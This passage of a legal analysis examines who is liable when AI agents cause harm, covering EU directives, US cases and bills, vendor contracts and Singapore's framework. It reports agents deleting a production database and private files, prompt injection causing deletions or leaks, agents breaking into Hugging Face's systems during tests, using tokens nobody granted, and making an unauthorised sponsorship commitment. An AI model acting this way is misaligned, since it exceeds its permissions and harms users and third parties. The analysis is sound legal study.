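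In this example, the causal link should be fairly easy to prove once the consumer has the integrator's log of tool calls. Showing which component was defective is harder, since the evidence is spread across three companies. Under Germany's act, A&O Shearman reports, courts can order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers, so she could sue only the integrator and still seek evidence from the other two companies. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. Third parties may also withhold their trade secrets, which could include much of what a developer knows about its model.

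### Full compensation from one company

If more than one company is liable, Article 12(1) lets the consumer hold them jointly and severally liable, which means she can claim the whole sum from any of them. Suppose specialists recover the photos for €900, and the integrator and the storage company are both liable. She can collect all €900 from the integrator without waiting for the companies to agree on the root cause. The integrator can then seek a share from the storage company under national law.

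The companies' contracts can affect how they divide the €900, but under Article 15 they cannot limit or exclude the companies' liability to her. A clause in the assistant's terms of service that capped damages at one month's subscription would not reduce her claim under the directive. Under Article 12(2), an integrator that has agreed not to pass claims on to a small software maker has no right of recourse against it and bears the cost itself. This can save a two-person component maker from ruin, and the consumer is still compensated.

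If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, Article 8(1) also makes its importer or authorised representative liable. This matters for AI because many of the largest developers are American. However, a representative may be unable to pay damages, and A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for representatives.

### Attackers, leaks and the value of photographs

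Suppose the assistant deleted the photos because a stranger had planted instructions in an email. Under Article 13(1), the companies cannot reduce their liability by blaming a third party if a defect also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The rule suits prompt injection, where the attacker is often impossible to find. But the consumer must first establish a defect, and companies will probably dispute whether the public can expect an agent to withstand such an attack.

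The result changes if the stranger's email makes the assistant send him the photos instead of deleting them. The directive provides compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, but recital 20 distinguishes this from leaked data, and under recital 24 a privacy infringement does not by itself trigger liability. The consumer would have to rely on data-protection law or another kind of claim. Leaks like those demonstrated with GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot therefore fall largely outside these rules, although they are harder to undo than a deletion.

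Even a successful claim for the deleted photos may be worth very little. If the consumer has a backup or the storage company restores the files for free, under recital 20 she has not automatically suffered a material loss. If recovery costs money, she can claim the cost. If recovery is impossible, most of her loss is sentimental, and Article 6(2) compensates for non-material loss only as far as national law does. German law generally awards money for such loss only where a statute provides for it, so she could receive less for permanently losing 15,000 photos than for a €900 recovery. The directive therefore gives companies a rather weak financial reason to prevent permanent deletion of private data.

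### Why a business like PocketOS could not claim

A European company that lost its production database as PocketOS did would have no claim under the directive for the loss. Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons. Article 6(1)(c) also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a self-employed programmer who lost his clients' records couldn't claim for them either.

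The exclusion for data is broader than the one for other property. A person who uses a laptop for both work and private life can claim compensation if a defective product destroys it, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. Recital 22 excludes data used even partly for professional purposes, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. If the consumer with the photo archive sold some of the pictures, she would probably lose her claim for those, and the companies might dispute the rest.

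The drivers who arrived to collect cars after the PocketOS deletion are natural persons, but the directive would not help them. Its rules on who is liable cover the loss of a family's photos but not of business records, which is where the drivers' bookings were held. Any money they lost by not getting a car would probably count as pure economic loss, which recital 24 excludes. The people and firms harmed in such a case would have to rely on contracts or on national laws that usually require proof of fault. There, a cap on damages in a hosting contract may be valid, and claimants cannot use the directive's presumptions.

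A manufacturer can avoid liability under Article 11(1)(a) by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer might use this defence if its unreleased research model damaged a private person's files during internal tests. Jahangir (2026) noted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents had intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and before a product's release.

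### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on artificial intelligence, sets safety duties for companies and lets authorities enforce them, but it does not give victims a right to compensation. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name.

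Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruitment firm that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider and has to manage risks, keep documentation and arrange human oversight. The assistant's original provider has to cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the firm needs, but it can avoid much of this duty by clearly stating in its terms that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

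Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including those that provide models, tools or services, to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The rule would have helped an integrator that couldn't find out how often a model followed planted instructions.

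Most of the agents in these disputes would not benefit from it, because a coding assistant that deletes a database, or a home assistant that deletes photos, is normally not high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

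Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, they could indirectly affect compensation. If a high-risk system fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement and injures someone the requirement was meant to protect, Article 10(2)(b) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires the court to presume that the system was defective. A company that became the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act could then find it harder to defend against a claim for damages.

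### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission planned a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability does not cover. It proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The proposal covered fault-based claims under national law. Businesses as well as individuals could have claimed for any kind of damage that national law compensates, so a European company in PocketOS's position could have claimed for its lost data. The proposal would also have applied to negligent deployers, which the product directive generally does not cover because they manufacture nothing. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that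 a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the output. That link is often the hardest part to prove, since a claimant can rarely show that better testing would have prevented a particular tool call.

The proposal would have been less useful in cases involving ordinary agents. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and for other systems the presumption applied only if the court thought the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would still have had to establish fault, which the product directive doesn't require. Businesses therefore lost some help with evidence when the proposal was withdrawn, but compensation would not have been easy to obtain under it.

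Members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the proposal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. Her argument does not address compensation, because a regulator can fine a company under the AI Act without the victim receiving anything. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

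Italy has introduced some similar rules. Mondaq reports that a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system new ways to obtain evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. If Italian courts apply it to businesses, a company in Milan whose database an agent deleted would find it easier to claim than a company in Munich with the same loss.

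## Court rulings, bills and vendor contracts in the United States and Canada

Congress has not passed a law on liability for AI agents, so American courts apply older rules on negligence, defective products, contracts and hacking. Under several of those rules, a company can't avoid liability by blaming its software, but the rules don't settle which company has to pay.

### Rules against blaming the software

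The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

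The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The company that made the chatbot was not a party, so the case shows only that a deployer is responsible to its customers for what its software tells them. The case did not address whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from its supplier.

Since 1 January 2026, according to PYMNTS, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law does not create a new right to compensation, and a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants may still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

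Under AB 316, the integrator in the accounting firm example could not defend itself by saying that the model chose the clients' tax records on its own, but it could say that the firm had given the assistant access to every folder. The law therefore stops the companies from blaming the model but lets them blame each other. The forbidden defence can be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. "Nobody could have foreseen that the model would go looking for a token" is a claim about foreseeability, even though it rests entirely on the model's unexpected behaviour.

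Older law treats software in much the same way. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an "agent" in the legal sense. A company therefore cannot claim that its software acted independently. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) points to a similar rule for contracts in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under that act, the use of an "electronic agent" to form a contract does not by itself invalidate the contract, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

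Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can sometimes undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. This gives companies a reason to build confirmation steps. The rule probably doesn't cover errors made by the individual's own software.

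The natural defendant is an agent's user if the agent is considered a tool, or its maker if it is considered a product. Senator Josh Hawley prefers to call such systems products. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he told a hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. An agent can accurately be called both, so neither description can settle a dispute between a user and a maker.

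### A model supplied as a component

A claimant who sues for negligence has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*, reporting on a discussion for congressional staff). A model developer's disclosures can help either side. If a system card describes a model that uses tokens nobody gave it, the claimant can cite the card to show that the developer foresaw the danger, and the developer can cite it to show that it warned integrators.

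Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the care its maker took. American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. But Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over the suicide of a teenager who had used its app. The court also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. This early ruling means only that the claims could succeed if the evidence supports them.

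The claim against Google relied on a rule for companies that supply parts. The maker of a component is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable, even if somebody builds it into a dangerous product.

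A claim that a model was itself a defective component would usually concern its design. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Comparisons between models are therefore more useful to claimants than under the European directive, where a better product does not by itself prove a defect. A claimant could present the two models that resisted every attack in the concert-ticket tests as proof that a safer design existed. The developer would probably reply that the safer models cost more or came out later, and that a few lines of the site's own code would have removed the risk more cheaply.

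Substantial participation is easier to judge at the extremes. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model and answers technical questions probably has not participated substantially, while one whose engineers helped choose the tools, write the prompt and set the permissions probably has. A developer that trains a model on its own published tools, as Anthropic does, falls somewhere in between. An integrator that adopts those tools uses part of Anthropic's design but still decides which accounts to connect.

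The rule fits the API argument well when the integrator is the defendant, because the integrator combined an imperfect model with a dangerous tool. It is less useful against an API provider, since hosting a database looks more like a service than a product, and claims about services normally require proof of negligence.

### Losses that are only financial

The harm in *Garcia* was a death. A claimant who has lost only money has much less recourse under tort law, which includes negligence and product liability. Under the economic-loss rule, a person generally cannot sue in tort for a financial loss unless it results from an injury or damage to the person's own property. If a defective product damages only itself, the buyer likewise has to rely on the contract of sale.

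The California Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule in 2019 to businesses near a long gas leak that had driven many residents away. The businesses had lost customers, but the leak had not damaged their property, so they could not recover their lost income from the gas company through a negligence claim. The usual justification for the rule is that one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, and that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance.

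After the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS could claim against Cursor and Railway under its contracts with them, up to any limits in those contracts. It may have had no contract with Anthropic, and a negligence claim against Anthropic would run into the economic-loss rule unless PocketOS persuaded a court that the database was its property. American courts have not settled whether data counts as property. The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS, and the drivers had one with the rental firms. Each could claim against the company it had a contract with, but the company best placed to prevent the loss might be two or three contracts away.

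The justification for the rule is reasonable for PocketOS, which chose its suppliers and could have bought insurance. It is weak for a driver who had never heard of Railway, and even weaker for a company that a stranger's agent breaks into, which had no chance to negotiate anything.

The rule has exceptions, including negligent misrepresentation, which covers financial losses that people suffer by relying on careless statements. Moffatt had lost only money, and the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A customer can therefore sue more easily over an agent's false statement than over an agent silently deleting their booking.

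Some statutes also allow claims for purely financial losses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, lets a victim of unauthorised access sue if the loss is at least $5,000. Whether the Act applies to agents depends on who "accesses" a computer when an agent does so, and on whether anyone intended the access.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, became the first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, in a case where nobody had deleted or stolen anything. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for customers. Amazon sued after technical blocks and a formal letter failed to keep the Assistant out.

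Customers had allowed the Assistant to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had forbidden it. An earlier ruling favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the decision meant that an agent's continued access could be unlawful despite the user's consent.

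The appeals court cancelled the injunction without choosing between the two permissions. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains its reasoning. The browser runs on the customer's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, but only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that it is "the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help.

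The judges also rejected Amazon's argument that Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to gain access. They held that the Assistant itself, however advanced, could not be the one gaining access either, because the CFAA "contemplates access by a person". Finally, they relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same words of the CFAA govern both lawsuits and prosecutions, so Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

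ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court asked whose technology accessed Amazon's computers, not whether Perplexity had authorisation. A company whose own servers log in to a customer's account may still face the rule from *Power Ventures*. The court was ruling on a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. It expressly left tort claims open and said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

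The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right. The result rests on a persuasive reading of a law against computer break-ins, but it would be a poor general test of responsibility because it depends so much on where the software runs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and outside websites. A company could do this by moving its browser from its own servers to the customer's computer, but that wouldn't change how likely the agent is to buy the wrong thing.

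The ruling also creates a risk for customers. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a site owner who objects to what an agent did may hold the user responsible first, even though the user didn't write the instructions that Perplexity's servers sent.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It began as a discussion draft in June. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the draft would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit agents that their customers choose. On those platforms, the user's permission would therefore prevail over the platform's objection. The customer's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, which is close to a legal requirement of least privilege. Agents would also owe their users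 a legal duty of loyalty.

### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Perplexity's defence would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The difficulty there is intent.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes intentional access without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to Justice Department instructions quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the current CFAA for a charge over such incidents.

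Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the opposite case to a Senate hearing. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports on the breach, they would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession. His comparison is a fair criticism of the law, because the victim's loss is the same whether the intruder is an employee or an AI agent, but it doesn't show that OpenAI committed a crime under current law. An employee who breaks into a computer has their own intent, which courts can sometimes attribute to the employer. When the intruder is a program that the law treats as a tool, there may be no guilty intent to attribute.

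Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that the first company whose model broke out of a test could say it had not known this was possible, but that no company can say so after the second, third or fourth case. His argument is strong for negligence, which depends on what a company should have foreseen. It is weaker for the CFAA, because a developer may know that about one run in 20,000 will end in a break-in and still not know that a particular agent is inside a particular company's server. Criminal lawyers usually call consciously accepting such a risk recklessness, and the department's instructions require more than that.

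Evidence of what a company's staff knew could change the result. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert on 27 June. If an employee saw that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue, a prosecutor could identify who made that decision and when. More thorough monitoring, which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, will make such evidence more common.

Claimants have turned to other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute and its unfair-competition law. The Ninth Circuit described the California computer-crime statute as covering the person "accessing or causing the access", which fits a company that started the agents better than the federal wording does. OpenAI can still argue that it did not act knowingly. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and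 its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. Dickinson Wright describes this as a consumer-protection case, which avoids the question of what anyone intended an agent to do.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is meant to close the gap in the hacking law. The bill would set separate rules for the companies and people who operate agents and for the developers who build them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

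| | Who is covered | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA today | The person who gains access | Intentional access, with knowledge of the facts that made it unauthorised |
| The bill, for operators | Anyone who runs an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Running the agent knowingly, plus recklessness |
| The bill, for developers | A developer that failed to add reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |

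It is unclear whose recklessness counts under the rule for operators. MeriTalk describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent "that recklessly causes" the damage, but recklessness normally means that a person saw a risk and ignored it, which is hard to apply to a program. Hawley's own outline is clearer, since he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A firm that switched off every approval step and gave an agent its administrators' passwords would then risk liability, while a firm that kept the vendor's safeguards probably would not.

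It would be easy to show that the leading developers meet the knowledge requirement, because they test their models' hacking skill and publish the results. A developer couldn't avoid liability by skipping the tests, because "had reason to know" covers those who should have found out. Disputes would therefore mostly be about which safeguards are reasonable, such as whether training a model is enough when the developer could also have isolated it.

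Attaching criminal penalties to a "reason to know" standard is severe, because that phrase normally describes negligence and criminal law usually requires more than negligence for a prison sentence. Murphy said heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley has said the proposal would also increase criminal penalties. Participants in the discussion Keith reported warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law, although they noted that some statutes accept recklessness.

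The bill would allow the US attorney general and the states' attorneys general to ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. It would do little to help PocketOS, because the company's agent had a working token and made a destructive mistake. The bill does not cover API providers, so a company whose interface erased a customer's data on a single request would face no new legal risk.

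The bill had apparently not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen if it did. It has a sponsor from each party, but its prospects are doubtful because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

### What vendor contracts can and cannot do

Senators propose to make developers liable for harm, but Dickinson Wright reports that "one of the biggest builders" of AI agents, which it does not name, updated its commercial terms so that a business customer is "solely responsible" when the AI makes a mistake.

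Such a clause makes some sense because the developer cannot see which accounts a customer connects or whether the customer keeps backups. But the customer cannot retrain the model, and a clause that covers every mistake makes the customer pay even for a fault that only the developer could have found or fixed. It also weakens the developer's financial reason to look for such faults.

The protection that developers offer customers is mostly against copyright claims. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an indemnity for business customers, promising to cover the cost of certain copyright claims over what the models produce. A developer chooses its own training data, so it can estimate that risk and accept it. A copyright indemnity does not cover the harm if a customer's agent deletes a database or breaks into a supplier's network.

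Business contracts for software also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If a firm pays $500 a month for an agent and the agent's mistake costs it $300,000, such a cap would limit the firm's recovery to $6,000, or 2 per cent of its loss, even if the vendor admitted fault. The economic-loss rule often prevents the firm from recovering the rest in tort, so $6,000 may be all it can get.

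A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. Suppose the same firm's agent breaks into an unrelated company's systems and causes $1 million of damage. That company never agreed to the cap or the words "solely responsible", so neither limits what it can claim from the developer. It would still need a valid claim, which may be difficult for the reasons above.

The contract can still determine who finally pays. If the firm promised to indemnify the developer, the developer can pay the injured company and then demand the money back from the firm, but it can recover only what the firm is able to pay. If both are liable for the full $1 million and the firm has only $200,000, the developer loses $800,000 despite the indemnity. Developers that sell to many small businesses therefore get less protection from these clauses than the wording suggests.

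The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, says that contracts between businesses and their vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

Some proposals would limit liability clauses even between businesses. The *AI LEAD Act*, a product-liability bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, goes further and would void any business contract that shifts liability away from a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable models. A complete ban would protect small customers who have no power to negotiate. It would also stop a large bank from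 accepting more of the risk in return for a lower price, even if the bank has better security staff than the developer and could prevent the loss more cheaply.

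## Proposals for dividing responsibility among the parties

The argument for letting a large bank accept more of the risk relies on the idea from the economics of law that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Other proposals divide responsibility by who controlled the agent's steps, by who accepted whose output, or by each organisation's role.

The proposals divide responsibility differently even in simple cases, such as that of the accounting firm whose assistant permanently deleted clients' tax records instead of old test files. Nobody attacked the system, the integrator's program did not ask for confirmation, and the firm had no backup.

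### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention. If the law makes the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, pay for them, that party has to compare the two costs itself, and courts don't have to decide which precautions it should take.

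Suppose the storage company has 10,000 business customers, who together lose $2 million a year when agents delete the wrong files. All the figures here are invented.

| Precaution | Who pays for it | Yearly cost | Loss it prevents | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undo in the API | Storage company | $600,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,300,000 |
| A confirmation dialog | Integrator | $100,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |
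| A separate backup for every customer | Customers | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The storage company is the cheapest cost avoider because its undo saves the most after subtracting its cost, even though the dialog costs the least. If the company has to pay for the deletions, it will spend $600,000 on the undo to avoid $1.9 million in losses. Adding the dialog as well would cost $100,000 and prevent only $40,000 of the remaining $100,000 loss, so it would no longer be worthwhile. The table leaves out the model developer because outsiders can't tell what it would cost to train a model that picks the wrong folder half as often.

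The test is harder to apply when two precautions work only together. A 48-hour undo doesn't help a firm that notices the loss on the third day, and an alert about a deletion is useless if nobody can reverse it. If the storage company has to build the undo and the integrator has to send the alert, neither can prevent the loss alone. In doubtful cases, Calabresi favoured holding liable the party that could most easily bargain with the others. Here that is probably the storage company, which can make alerts a condition of using its API.

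The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply may also be unable to foresee how people will use its product. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A storage company that built its API before agents existed could still have foreseen mistaken deletions, because people make them too. It has more difficulty foreseeing the size of the loss, because only the customer knows whether a folder holds holiday pictures or ten years of tax records. That is a reason to make the storage company pay for ordinary losses and leave customers to insure against exceptional ones.

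The most serious objection is that courts rarely have such figures, and that some precaution nearly always looks cheap after an accident. But courts can manage without exact figures when the difference is large. Railway, for example, needed only days to extend an existing deletion delay to its API.

### The interaction-based framework

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from what the user asked the agent to do, which a comparison of costs ignores. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action by how people's plans fit together. In Yao's view, an AI agent is not a true partner, but people delegate to it as if it were, and harm arises when its steps depart from the plan they endorsed.

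Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the AI gives advice and a person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. A court would classify the harmful step by checking four questions against the log:

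1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible, without confirmation?

The accounting firm's employee set a goal, and the model permanently deleted a folder that it misidentified as old tests. The token allowed the deletion, and nobody confirmed it. This is collaborative planning, so Yao would apply the test that separates employees from independent contractors. Someone who hires a contractor chooses the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The firm's employee likewise chose only a result, so responsibility would move to whoever let the agent take such steps unchecked, mainly the integrator.

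If the agent had instead finished the job and then erased the archive to cut the firm's storage bill, it would have adopted a new goal. Yao compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee departs so far from the job that the employer is no longer liable. The user would not be responsible, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

An agent can take an unwanted step without drifting from its user's goal. Yao cites a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classifies this as an unauthorised means to the man's own goal.

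Yao would judge agents by whether they ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode may bear more of the loss, but only if the warning was specific and the permission limited. Under this rule, PocketOS's share of the loss would depend on whether it had switched off Cursor's approvals and what Cursor had told it about the danger.

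The contractor comparison is a reason to release the user from liability, but it doesn't settle who should pay instead. A client can sue a human contractor, who may carry insurance, but nobody can collect money from an agent. Yao replies that the agent's maker resembles someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools and set no limits, but several companies may fit that description. For the Davos case, Yao names the developer, tool provider and deployer as possible defendants without dividing the loss among them.

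The framework also has the odd effect of making an agent's makers responsible for handling a risk that the API provider creates. A deletion counts as high-risk only because the storage company offers no undo, yet the agent's makers have the duty to ask for confirmation. This duty would at least give them a reason to choose storage services with an undo, where fewer deletions would need confirmation.

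### Responsibility for accepting a suggestion

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) divides responsibility at each point where one program passes something to another. He uses Promise Theory, which he first developed to model software that manages computers. A promise in this theory is any signal of what something will do, so a door handle's shape counts as a promise that it will open the door. Under the theory, nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. From this he derives the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives something chooses whether to accept it and is responsible for that choice.

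The model is responsible for accepting the prompt and replying to it. The integrator's program is responsible for acting on the reply, "no matter how inappropriate" it is, and the program's owner is ultimately responsible for the program. The storage API is downstream of the program, so it is responsible for allowing the deletion.

Burgess then passes much of the storage company's responsibility back to its users. Users who accept the terms and conditions agree to use the service at their own risk, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs and for keeping its advertised promises. If the storage company's documentation said that deletions were permanent, the company kept its promise. Calabresi's test gives nearly the opposite result.

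An integrator cannot realistically promise to check everything the model suggests. The integrator's program can check that a folder is on a permitted list, but only the employee knows which files she meant. If an agent makes 50,000 calls a month, a person who spends 20 seconds checking each one needs about 278 hours, more than a full-time job. If only 100 of those calls are permanent deletions, checking just the deletions takes about 33 minutes. An integrator can therefore promise to reject deletions outside a named folder and to ask a person about the rest. Burgess's theory allows for such partial promises.

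The strongest criticism of the principle is that it requires little of model developers. Someone who is free to refuse something may still be unable to judge it. A diner can refuse a meal, but the restaurant is still responsible for serving spoiled fish. Burgess accepts that negligence by an upstream party can shift the blame, and that a chain of responsibility may not end with a single party. He also notes that a dissatisfied customer can watch a supplier more closely or switch to another. This puts pressure on developers only if integrators can see how often each model fails, and some developers publish little data on failure rates.

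### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The parties it identifies are model developers, platform providers, tool and API providers, system providers, deployers and end users. Nearly all of its advice is for deployers, which it holds accountable for what their agents do.

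IMDA advises deployers to apply least privilege, test and monitor their agents, and require a person's approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. It also advises them to settle each supplier's obligations by contract, and to ask suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and to provide logs of tool calls and API keys with narrow permissions. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA says the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less access. It says end users should follow the deployer's policies, attend training and report problems.

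The accounting firm is the deployer, so under this advice it should have kept the tax records out of the assistant's reach and required approval for permanent deletions. IMDA prefers to enforce such limits in software rather than in a prompt. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos sorts IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person can realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60 per cent of requests without an engineer and is not allowed to handle the riskiest 10 per cent. A permanent deletion would probably belong in the riskiest group, while a reversible deletion might not.

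Compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that the minister, Josephine Teo, thought it "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's error, but said that consumer protection laws still apply. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that the government was still reviewing its safeguards in October. A week later, IMDA introduced a guide to testing agents and a scheme to accredit testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

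This approach gives most of the work to the party that may have the least bargaining power. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, restricts suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own systems by default. A small accounting firm can rarely negotiate such terms. The firm can still decline to connect its most valuable folders, and it may benefit from controls that suppliers build to win customers like MSD. But if courts start to treat the framework as evidence of reasonable care, the framework's detailed advice could count against the firm. The storage company, meanwhile, could point out that the framework never recommended that it build an undo feature.

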